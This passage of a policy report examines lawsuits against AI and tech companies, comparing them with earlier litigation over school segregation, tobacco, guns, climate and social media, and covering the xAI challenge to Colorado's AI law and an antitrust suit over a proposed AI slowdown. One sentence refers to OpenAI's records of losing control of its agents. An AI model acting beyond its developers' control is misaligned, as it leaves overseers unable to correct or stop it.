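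Adults got much less from these changes. Six of the eight users in the original petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases were over 18, so a teen version would not have helped them. OpenAI has also used its reforms as a defence, responding to the eight states' suits that many other AI products lack ChatGPT's age-specific protections (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*).

### How secrecy blocks the pressure

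Before handing over sensitive documents, a company usually asks the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see them and what the lawyers may do with them. Judges have good reasons to agree, since the documents may contain trade secrets or strangers' private conversations, and companies produce them faster if they don't have to fight over each one. But if a lawyer finds proof that the company knew of a danger, the order may bar them from showing it to a legislator, a reporter or another family.

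A judge can seal a document that a lawyer files in court. Tech Policy Press' *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design* describes an internal analysis by TikTok's safety and algorithm teams that became public only because Bloomberg reported on it despite a seal. Leaks like this are too unpredictable for a campaign to rely on.

A confidential settlement can hide even more, including what the company paid and whether it promised any safeguards. The agreement may also require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the documents, so the next family has to start again. A settlement doesn't necessarily silence the plaintiff, though, and Garcia has kept campaigning since hers. Outsiders learn more from cases brought by attorneys general, who usually publish their settlements.

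### Designing a court order that works

*Designing Technology Remedies*, which Tech Justice Law published with two university centres in May 2026, advises plaintiffs on what to ask for once they can win or settle. Chapman and colleagues argue that damages alone rarely change a company that can easily afford them. They want courts to combine three types of order.

Orders to prevent harm would change the product. A judge could ban responses that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, or restrict what a chatbot remembers about its users. If a feature is acceptable for some people, the judge could require it to be off by default. Orders to mitigate harm would give users and parents better tools, and the company would have to prove that these work, for example by showing that parents can find the controls and that the content they block disappears.

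Governance orders would change how the company makes decisions. A senior compliance officer would be responsible for making sure the company obeys the order, and staff bonuses could no longer reward the behaviour that caused the harm. The opioid settlements set a precedent by stopping several drug companies from paying staff according to how many opioids they sold. An independent monitor could inspect records and interview employees. The company would also have to keep records of its safety tests and, where relevant, its reasons for rejecting a safeguard.

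Chapman and colleagues propose countering secrecy by making the company fund a public archive of documents from the litigation. Minnesota's 1998 tobacco settlement created one, and researchers have since based hundreds of publications on the industry's documents. The company would also have to keep measuring harm, so that it couldn't protect itself by ending its research. Chapman and colleagues leave out two common remedies, staff training and asking users for consent, because neither has worked well.

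One of their measurement proposals fits social media better than chatbots. They want companies to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare that group with everyone else. A chatbot company would have to keep an old model running for the exempt group, and if the change was meant to stop the model from encouraging suicide, those users would still be exposed to that danger.

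Chapman and colleagues concede that court-appointed monitors of American police departments have also had mixed results, and that governance orders can turn into box-ticking. They think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to supervise years of measurement.

Tech Justice Law represents families in these suits, so it has an interest in ambitious remedies. Foundation for Freedom Online's *Censorship Through Lawfare* attacks the wider project as an attempt to rewrite online speech by forcing companies to change their designs. This objection is strongest against an order that limits what a chatbot may say, and much weaker against one that requires a company to keep its test results or stop rewarding staff for addictive features. Such governance orders would also be the most useful against larger dangers from AI, because a monitor who can read safety tests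 and question employees could check a model for hacking ability as easily as for flattery.

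## What earlier litigation campaigns achieved

The chatbot suits are too recent for anyone to know whether the changes that followed them will last. Campaigns over schools, cigarettes, guns and greenhouse gases have longer records, but scholars still argue about the effects of most of them, usually because nobody can observe what would have happened without the lawsuits. The newer suits against social media companies rest on the same kind of design claim as the chatbot suits, and in 2026 they produced verdicts and a very large settlement.

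### Southern schools after *Brown*

The NAACP wanted to end legal segregation, and in 1954 it won the ruling it had asked for. For the next ten years hardly any Southern schools changed. Gerald Rosenberg, the political scientist who compared litigation to flypaper, collected attendance figures for the 11 states of the former Confederacy in *The Hollow Hope* (1991):

| School year | Black pupils attending school with white pupils |
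|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

The measure is generous, since it counts a Black child whose school had only a few white pupils. Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues likewise find in *Southern Schools* that 98% of Black pupils in the South were still in all-Black schools when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

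The Act forbade discrimination in any school district that took federal money, and it let the Justice Department sue. Until then a Black family usually had to sue its own district, and might suffer for it, as Harry Briggs had. In 1965 Congress greatly increased federal spending on schools, so a district that stayed segregated stood to lose much more money.

Rosenberg concluded that American courts can "almost never be effective producers of significant social reform". He argued that judges can enforce only the rights the law already recognises, need support from politicians, and have no money or staff to carry out their orders. He allowed that courts can help when somebody else supplies rewards or penalties, or when local officials want an excuse to act. His figures show, for example, that in the border states, where white resistance was weaker, about 40% of Black pupils attended school with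 white pupils by 1956. He also found little sign of indirect effects, such as a lasting rise in press coverage of civil rights after *Brown*.

One reply to Rosenberg is that the largest jump in the same table, from 32% to 86%, followed two more Supreme Court rulings. In *Green v. County School Board* (1968) the Court demanded plans that would actually integrate schools, and in *Alexander v. Holmes County* (1969) it told districts to stop delaying. Judges achieved a great deal once Congress and the executive supported them, which fits Rosenberg's conditions better than his conclusion. The historian David Garrow objected to Rosenberg's account of the activists. Four days after *Brown*, Jo Ann Robinson, who led a Black women's group in Montgomery, Alabama, wrote to warn the mayor of a possible bus boycott. The boycott began the next year, and a federal lawsuit ended segregation on the city's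 buses.

Klarman (1994), in *How Brown Changed Race Relations*, argued instead that *Brown* helped civil rights by enraging its opponents. Klarman later wrote that the decision's immediate effect was to crystallise white resistance and radicalise Southern politics. Voters turned to extreme segregationists such as George Wallace, who lost the 1958 race for governor of Alabama as the more moderate candidate and won in 1962 as a hardliner. Such officials ordered or tolerated violence against peaceful marchers in Birmingham and Selma. Northern viewers saw the violence on television, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and then the Voting Rights Act. Other historians had already established the individual steps, and Klarman claimed originality only for connecting them.

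This causal chain is long, and some of its steps would have happened without *Brown*. Sit-ins and freedom rides also provoked white officials, and Klarman thinks that deeper social changes would eventually have ended segregation anyway. Mark Tushnet, the historian of the NAACP's campaign, called this account largely determinist and thought it undervalued the principle *Brown* announced, which reached far beyond Southern schools. In *Judicial Power and Civil Rights Reconsidered*, Bernstein and Somin criticised Klarman's broader scepticism about courts, arguing that some earlier Supreme Court decisions had protected Black Americans even when politicians were hostile.

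Like Rosenberg, Klarman credits school integration to the Justice Department's enforcement of the 1964 Act and the threat of losing federal funds, according to History News Network's *Michael Klarman*. They disagree about whether *Brown* helped to produce the Act. If Klarman is right, it did, but through events that no lawyer could have planned or would have chosen for the marchers.

### Cigarettes

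Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 suits against tobacco companies. They won twice at trial and lost both cases on appeal. The companies argued that smokers had known the risks and chosen to take them. They also refused to settle and made every case as expensive as they could. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in an internal memo that the company won by making its opponents spend all their money.

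Rose Cipollone's family got further than most plaintiffs who sued tobacco companies. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that federal labelling laws pre-empted some of the family's claims but not others. The family then dropped the suit, which had already cost its lawyers far more than the jury had awarded.

The companies' position worsened quickly in 1994. In April the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks newspapers were quoting documents that a paralegal had copied at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, one of the seven. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Minnesota's lawyers later obtained tens of millions more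 pages through discovery, and these became the core of the public archive that researchers still use.

Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, also sued that May, seeking the money the state had spent treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health scheme for people on low incomes. Because the state was claiming for its own spending, the suit avoided the companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke. Other attorneys general copied the suit, often with private firms that agreed to work for a share of the proceeds.

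In 1997 the tobacco companies and the states negotiated a national deal that would also have limited the companies' liability in future suits. The deal needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate. Four states settled separately for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 accepted a deal worth about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies stopped using billboards and cartoon characters, closed their lobbying and research institutes, and paid for a foundation to discourage young people from smoking. The settlement did not protect them from suits by individual smokers.

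Most of the measurable effect came through prices. The payments depend on how many cigarettes a company sells, so they work like a tax, and the companies passed the cost on. They raised prices by about 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement, when a pack cost roughly $2.20. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by about 4%, so this rise of about 20% would have cut smoking by about 8%. Further price increases followed.

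Smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. Not all of that decline was due to the settlement, because many states raised their own cigarette taxes in the same years. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) isolated one part of the settlement's effect by comparing areas where teenagers had seen more or less of the foundation's "truth" advertisements. Smoking among the students they studied fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of that decline, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign.

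The states could have achieved more with the settlement money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that between 2000 and 2005 they put about 3.5% of it into tobacco control and used about 23% to cover budget shortfalls. They also came to depend on the companies' payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might not be able to make its settlement payments. More than 30 attorneys general, who had sued the industry a few years earlier, backed Philip Morris's request for a smaller bond.

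### Guns

New Orleans and Chicago sued gun makers within weeks of the tobacco settlement, and more than 30 cities and counties eventually did the same. Some of the tobacco lawyers helped them. The cities wanted the industry to pay for policing and medical care, and to change how it designed and sold guns.

Chicago's main claim was public nuisance. Undercover officers had gone to suburban gun shops and talked openly about wanting to settle scores or evade the city's handgun ban, and the shops sold them guns anyway. The city argued that manufacturers knowingly supplied these shops with more guns than lawful customers would buy, and it asked for $433 million. The manufacturers replied that they sold a legal product and could not control what criminals did with it. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed with them in 2004. Courts elsewhere dismissed many of the other suits, but the supreme courts of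 Ohio and Indiana each let one continue.

Smith & Wesson was the only large gun manufacturer to give way, signing an agreement with the Clinton administration and a group of cities in March 2000. The company promised to fit locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and stop supplying dealers who broke a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted it. Its British parent, which had bought it for $112 million in 1987, sold it for $15 million in 2001. The next administration did not enforce the agreement.

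In October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. It also required courts to dismiss pending suits of this kind. Congress complained in the statute's findings that plaintiffs were using the courts to get around the legislature. The law applies to individual victims as well as cities, so people who had nothing to do with the litigation campaign also lost most of their right to sue.

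Nobody has shown that the suits reduced shootings. About 28,900 Americans died by gunfire in 1999 and about 30,700 in 2005. These totals can't isolate the effect of the litigation, but they make a large effect unlikely. The main dispute about cause is whether the campaign was promising or already failing when Congress ended it. The cities had lost more often than they had won by 2005, which supports the view that it was failing. But the industry had asked for protection because a few cases had reached discovery and the costs were rising. Gun makers were also much smaller than tobacco companies, so a single large loss could have ruined one of them.

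Lawyers have occasionally used the Act's exceptions. One permits a suit if a company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and caused the harm by doing so. Under this exception, families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used Connecticut's consumer protection statute to challenge Remington's advertising, and the company's insurers paid $73 million in 2022. Mexico invoked the same exception in a suit over guns smuggled across its border, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its claim in 2025 in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

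### The climate cases

The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, and nearly 900 citizens sued the Netherlands in 2013 for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. The court took this figure from the lower end of a range that the UN's climate panel had set out for rich countries, and the Dutch government had accepted the science behind it. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 based on the rights to life and to family life, an approach that the European Court of Human Rights developed further in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

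Emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level. The first official estimate fell slightly short of the target, and a later one slightly exceeded it. In 2019 emissions had been about 18% below the 1990 level, so most of the remaining reduction came in 2020, a year with a pandemic, a mild winter and cheap natural gas. In 2021 emissions rose above the limit the court had set for 2020.

The lawsuit's estimated contribution depends on the baseline. In 2015 the government expected to cut emissions by up to 17% by 2020. By late 2019 its environmental assessment agency was forecasting a 23% cut, with a range of 19% to 26%. Some of the difference came from new accounting methods, and some from policies the government might have adopted anyway. The clearest effect was on the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam, which the government closed years ahead of schedule, citing the Urgenda order. Even that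 saving may overstate the climate benefit, because the European Union has a market in emission permits, and a plant in another country could use the permits Hemweg no longer needed. The EU cancels some surplus permits, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

An order against a company has proved harder to defend on appeal. In 2021 the same court ordered Shell to cut emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single oil company had to cut them.

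#### What investors think of a climate suit

Sato and colleagues, a team at the London School of Economics, measured the effect on companies in a different way. In *Impacts of Climate Litigation on Firm Value* they studied 108 climate suits against 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe, filed between 2005 and 2021. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around a piece of news with the price one would otherwise expect. In its simplest form the calculation for company i on day t is

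abnormal return = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢ × Rₘₜ),

where Rᵢₜ is the change in the company's share price and Rₘₜ is the change in the whole market. The researcher estimates α and β from a period before the news. α is the stock's usual drift, and β measures how strongly it moves with the market. Suppose the market falls 1% on the day of a filing, and a company with α = 0 and β = 1.2 falls 1.8%. Its expected change was −1.2%, so its abnormal return is −0.6%. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the total effect of the news.

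On average, a filing or a ruling against a company lowered its value by 0.41%. The biggest fossil fuel and cement producers lost more: 0.57% after a filing and 1.5% after an unfavourable judgment. At those rates, an oil company worth $200 billion would lose about $1.1 billion in value after a filing and $3 billion after an unfavourable judgment.

An oil company's shares can easily move that much on an ordinary day, so the effect shows up only in an average over many cases, and other news in the same few days can distort it. The method also works only for companies with publicly traded shares. A lower share price doesn't prove that a company changed what it did, because investors may just expect legal bills. Still, the study supports the idea that a suit can cost a company something before anyone rules on it, and more if a judge then rules against the company.

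### Social media

The social media plaintiffs blamed the platforms' design for addiction, depression and anxiety among young users. They wanted compensation and safer products. About 9,800 cases were pending against the four biggest companies by late 2026, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported two jury verdicts against Meta in two days. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for putting profit ahead of children's safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Her case was a bellwether for more than 3,300 others in California's state courts. If each of those were worth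 $6 million, the total would be about $20 billion, though many must be weaker than hers.

The companies sought a new trial, arguing that Section 230 protected them, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. She noted that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content and found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what she saw on it, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia*, but here a jury had applied it to evidence. Both companies have appealed.

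A further award by the judge raised New Mexico's total to more than $940 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). In October the state won a separate case over Meta's statements about data privacy, and the judge set penalties of $25 billion. Meta intends to appeal this ruling too. If the penalties survive, New Mexico will have won more from Meta than nearly all the other states combined.

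#### How much Meta agreed to pay

The other attorneys general settled with Meta on 26 August, nine days into the Oakland trial of a case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. News reports put the deal at $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. Most of the difference comes from a separate agreement with Texas, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counts 51 attorneys general, excluding Texas, while Meta (2026) includes it and counts 52.

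Neither total is guaranteed. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives the firm amount for the multistate deal, and Meta gives it for the two agreements together:

| | Without Texas | With Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Meta must pay over ten years | $12.19 billion | about $12.7 billion |
| Meta pays only if YouTube and TikTok join | $4.91 billion | about $5.3 billion |
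| Maximum | $17.1 billion | about $18 billion |

Half of Meta's conditional payment depends on YouTube and half on TikTok. To release its half, each company must adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay an amount equal to Meta's conditional share. The guaranteed payments come to less than $1.3 billion a year, under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Florida's attorney general called the payouts "peanuts" and refused the deal.

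The changes to the products may matter more. Under-18s on Facebook and Instagram will get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees. If the rivals join, the limits tighten to one hour and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours, and pay for an independent auditor who reports to the states. Other terms, such as making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, only require Meta to keep doing what it already did, so counting them would exaggerate the settlement's effect.

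A federal judge approved the deal for 29 states on the day Meta announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. It is too early to measure the deal's effect on teenagers' health. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The company has an interest in seeing its rivals restricted too, but it is probably right, so a study of Instagram alone would miss their use of other apps.

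#### Why Meta settled

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who founded the children's media group Common Sense Media, credited both the "devastating evidence" at trial and pending legislation in California for the settlement. The jury had already heard from the head of Instagram and from employees who studied teenagers' use, and the states' lawyers expected to call Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts quoted in The Journal thought that figure unlikely or impossible.

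The trial best explains why Meta settled when it did. The states sued in 2023, and Meta held out for nearly three years, until the second week of testimony. By then, the March verdicts had shown that juries would accept the design theory. Meta may have agreed to product changes partly because pending legislation might soon have required them anyway.

Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports critics' concern that some of the terms the states won would have violated the Constitution if a legislature or a judge had imposed them. A company can agree to limit its own speech, so a settlement can go further than a statute. Attorneys general will find this useful, but teenagers who lose access to lawful speech had no part in the negotiation.

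Other defendants have begun to copy the deal's structure. TikTok settled with Alabama in September, days before trial, for up to $300 million if most states reach similar agreements. After the March verdict, individual plaintiffs also settled or dropped the next two cases chosen for trial. In the following case, Meta settled with a teenager days before jury selection, leaving Snap to defend the suit (Hindustan Times, *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit*). The appeals from the first verdict are therefore likely to resolve more legal questions than the thousands of cases that follow it.

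### How far the AI cases resemble these

No campaign succeeded through a single judgment. In the South, Congress paid school districts to desegregate, and the Justice Department sued those that didn't. State governments brought the cases that hurt the tobacco companies and Meta, after individual plaintiffs had spent years losing or waiting. Urgenda won against a government willing to obey its own courts. The cities that sued gun makers also had government backing, but the industry had more support in Congress.

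| Campaign | Closest match in AI litigation | Most important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Test cases meant to build towards a general rule | Congress has passed no general AI law for officials to enforce |
| Tobacco | States' suits over what developers knew | Doctors could count deaths from smoking, and the states could add up their bills |
| Guns | Suits over crimes committed by a chatbot's user | A developer can monitor, change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers |
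| Climate | The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development | The Dutch judges had an accepted number to put in their order |
| Social media | Suits over teenagers and chatbots | A chatbot produces its own words, so Section 230 is a weaker defence |

The suits over teenagers and chatbots most resemble the campaign that has just produced a settlement. They use the same legal theory, often against companies that can pay, and some of the same attorneys general have brought them. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told Schatz in *Connecticut AG* that other social media platforms "are next". He was more cautious about frontier developers, saying he wanted to learn from the companies while the states build rules for AI, though he has an open inquiry into OpenAI.

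A settlement with OpenAI could also include conditional terms like those in Meta's settlement. OpenAI complains that states want rules for one company instead of the whole industry. The states could respond by making OpenAI's strictest obligations take effect only when Anthropic and Google accept them too. That would suit age checks, but it would be a poor way to handle an immediate danger, because OpenAI could keep running unsafe tests while it waited for its rivals.

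The record is much less encouraging for catastrophic risk. Tobacco and social media lawyers had many injured people, and each new plaintiff strengthened the next case. Only the Urgenda plaintiffs sued mainly over harm still to come, and they could rely on decades of climate science and a target the government had trouble disputing. Shell escaped a similar order because no such target existed for a single company. A judge asked to set a safe limit on a model's capability would face the same problem or a worse one, because AI researchers agree far less about the chance of losing control than climate scientists do about warming.

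The role of internal documents is a more promising similarity. The tobacco companies lost their best defence when the public learned what they had known, and OpenAI's records of losing control of its agents could have a similar effect in California's suit. But the gun makers also faced discovery, and they responded by asking Congress for immunity, as some in the AI industry have begun to do.

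## How defendants, rivals and governments respond

Few industries can get immunity from Congress as the gun makers did, but a company that expects many lawsuits can influence the law by choosing which of them reach a judgment. The law professor Marc Galanter explained how in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), which distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who go often. A bereaved parent who sues OpenAI is a one-shotter facing a repeat player.

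The parent needs to win her own case, while OpenAI also has to think about future ones, so it may settle for more than a claim is worth to avoid a bad precedent, or spend more than that on litigation to get a good one. Galanter called this playing for rules. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead*, a later summary of his argument, says repeat players often quietly settle cases that could set a bad precedent. They may also refuse a settlement that a one-time litigant would accept, because settling too easily encourages later plaintiffs to ask for more.

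Suppose 100 similar claims against developers could go to appeal, and judges would side with the plaintiff in 40 of them. The developers recognise 30 of those 40 in advance and settle them. They fight the other 70, winning 60 and losing 10. Only 14% of the precedents then favour plaintiffs, even though no judge was biased and plaintiffs should have won 40% of the cases. The next family's lawyer reads those precedents and advises her client to accept less money, so developers can settle the next case they expect to lose for less. The mathematical model of case selection did not include a defendant who could settle cases to avoid bad precedents.

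A large body of research confirms that repeat players do better in court, according to *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*. Much of that research compares organisations with individuals. Organisations also have more money and better lawyers, so they would probably win more often even if none of them litigated to shape future legal rules.

Settling to avoid a ruling works only if the plaintiff accepts the offer. Galanter thought one-shotters could do better by organising, and some plaintiffs in AI cases are repeat players. An attorney general can refuse a generous offer because the state wants a ruling. Tech Justice Law would also like to hold out for a ruling but can't stop a client from settling.

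### What developers settle and what they fight

Anthropic's copyright settlement is the AI settlement that best fits Galanter's argument. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling on training, and other developers can still cite it. But the potential damages gave Anthropic a stronger reason to settle than precedent did. The law allows up to $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully, and with nearly half a million books the total could in theory have exceeded $70 billion.

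*Garcia* fits this pattern less well. Character Technologies tried to appeal Judge Conway's order immediately, and settled only after she refused permission. A company trying to shape the legal rules might well do that if it expected to win on appeal but not before a jury. Character Technologies might also have been short of money, since it declared bankruptcy nine months later.

OpenAI has chosen to fight cases that favor it. Tamlyn Hunt sued without a lawyer and had no injury of his own. In the Florida State University suits, the company can argue that ChatGPT gave publicly available facts to a man who then committed a crime. If OpenAI is litigating for favorable precedents, it should try to settle with Adam Raine's parents before their case reaches a jury, and appeal if it loses in Florida.

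Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, fights cases that look much harder to win. KQED reports that Musk folded it into SpaceX in February 2026 and that it became SpaceXAI in July. The NAACP sued it in April, alleging that it had no air permit when it installed the 27 gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi. SpaceXAI argued that the turbines were "mobile" and needed no permit. It also argued that private groups had no constitutional power to bring such suits, according to UA.News' *Mississippi court declines to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against SpaceX's AI unit*. The judge rejected both arguments on 30 October. The second was unlikely to succeed but worth trying, because a trial judge's rejection doesn't bind other judges and a win upheld on appeal could have severely restricted environmental suits by private groups.

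The Justice Department had asked the court in June to dismiss the NAACP's case, arguing that the data centre supports national security, as Tom's Hardware reported in *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The court also refused that request. A plaintiff suing an AI company may therefore face opposition from the federal government as well.

A defendant can also try to change who decides the case. SpaceXAI has asked to move a suit over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok, from California to Texas. In another case it has tried to invoke arbitration, which would have a private arbitrator decide the dispute instead of a court. Arbitration suits a company that expects to face similar suits, because the arbitrator's decision sets no precedent even if the company loses.

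### xAI against Colorado

Companies also use test cases to remove rules they dislike. In 2024 Colorado passed SB 205, the first broad state law on AI. It would have required AI developers, and companies using AI in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Violations could bring penalties of up to $20,000 each. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, but the legislature delayed its start until 30 June 2026, and even some consumer advocates criticised it.

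xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its four constitutional arguments:

- **Free speech.** The law would force xAI to change Grok's training and answers to match Colorado's views on contested subjects, and to publish statements about bias.
- **Interstate commerce.** It would regulate work done entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
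- **Vagueness.** It left important terms for the attorney general to define later.
- **Equal protection.** It exempted unequal treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The free-speech argument matters beyond Colorado. If a court held that training a model is protected expression, developers could cite the ruling against families who blame a chatbot's trained behaviour, a question Conway left open in *Garcia*. Companies would much rather make this argument while challenging an unpopular statute than while defending a suit brought by a mother whose teenager has died.

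On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). The department relied mainly on equal protection, arguing that a company can prevent unequal results only by taking race and sex into account.

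Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung halted enforcement through an order that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had agreed to (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*), though headlines described it as a court blocking the law. Colorado promised not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. xAI could wait to ask for that injunction until the state had finished writing rules under SB 205 or its replacement. Chung didn't decide whether the law was constitutional.

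The legislature then replaced the law with SB 189, which Polis signed on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, and mostly requires companies to tell people when AI was involved in a decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October, and enforcement was still suspended earlier that month, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

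xAI thus got most of what it wanted within five weeks and without a ruling. The suit probably sped up the repeal more than it caused it, because Polis's working group had published a proposal to amend the law three weeks before xAI sued. Colorado also gained something from the agreement. If it had fought and lost on free speech, other states' laws would have been in danger.

xAI did worse in Minnesota than in its earlier suit, which had better timing and a much easier target. In Minnesota it challenged a ban on software that makes realistic fake nude images of people. It sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect. The judge refused a preliminary injunction mainly because of that delay, and didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

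### The federal task force

The Justice Department's move in Colorado followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" laws for the task force, and Colorado's was the only one the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In July the administration published a proposal against state AI laws on ideological grounds. It still singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

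*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues) suggests that the government may be trying to pre-empt state law through litigation. An executive order can't pre-empt a state law by itself, so the task force has to find a conflict with a federal statute or the Constitution. The government's equal-protection argument wouldn't work against a law like California's, which makes developers publish plans for catastrophic risks and doesn't classify anyone by race or sex.

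A more general objection is that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). The Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The task force can still be effective without winning in court, because a small state may repeal a law rather than pay to defend it against the federal government.

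### A suit against slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and then to agree on common safety standards and limits on development. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies on behalf of other subscribers.

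Subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google allege that the competitors made an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

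Under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without asking about their effects, including agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise to slow development together could fall into the first group, where a safety justification would probably not save it. The firm thinks a court would see a plan to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently.

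The most relevant precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that defend a joint slowdown by saying that competition between them is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

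The subscribers' harder task is to prove that the companies agreed to anything. A public essay and some friendly replies may show only a shared opinion. Amodei also wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which suggests that he thought real negotiations hadn't started. Sam Altman's reply is more useful to the subscribers, since he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work".

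SpaceXAI tried to leave the class action and arbitrate its dispute, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let it leave (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an agreement, or whether one would be illegal.

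The suit could deter cooperation even if it fails. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the damages would be $720 million. Lawyers would reasonably advise the companies to stop discussing training limits with each other until the case is over. But Amodei was worried about antitrust law before anyone sued, so any hesitation can't be due to the suit alone. The suit also doesn't threaten his first proposal, since Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

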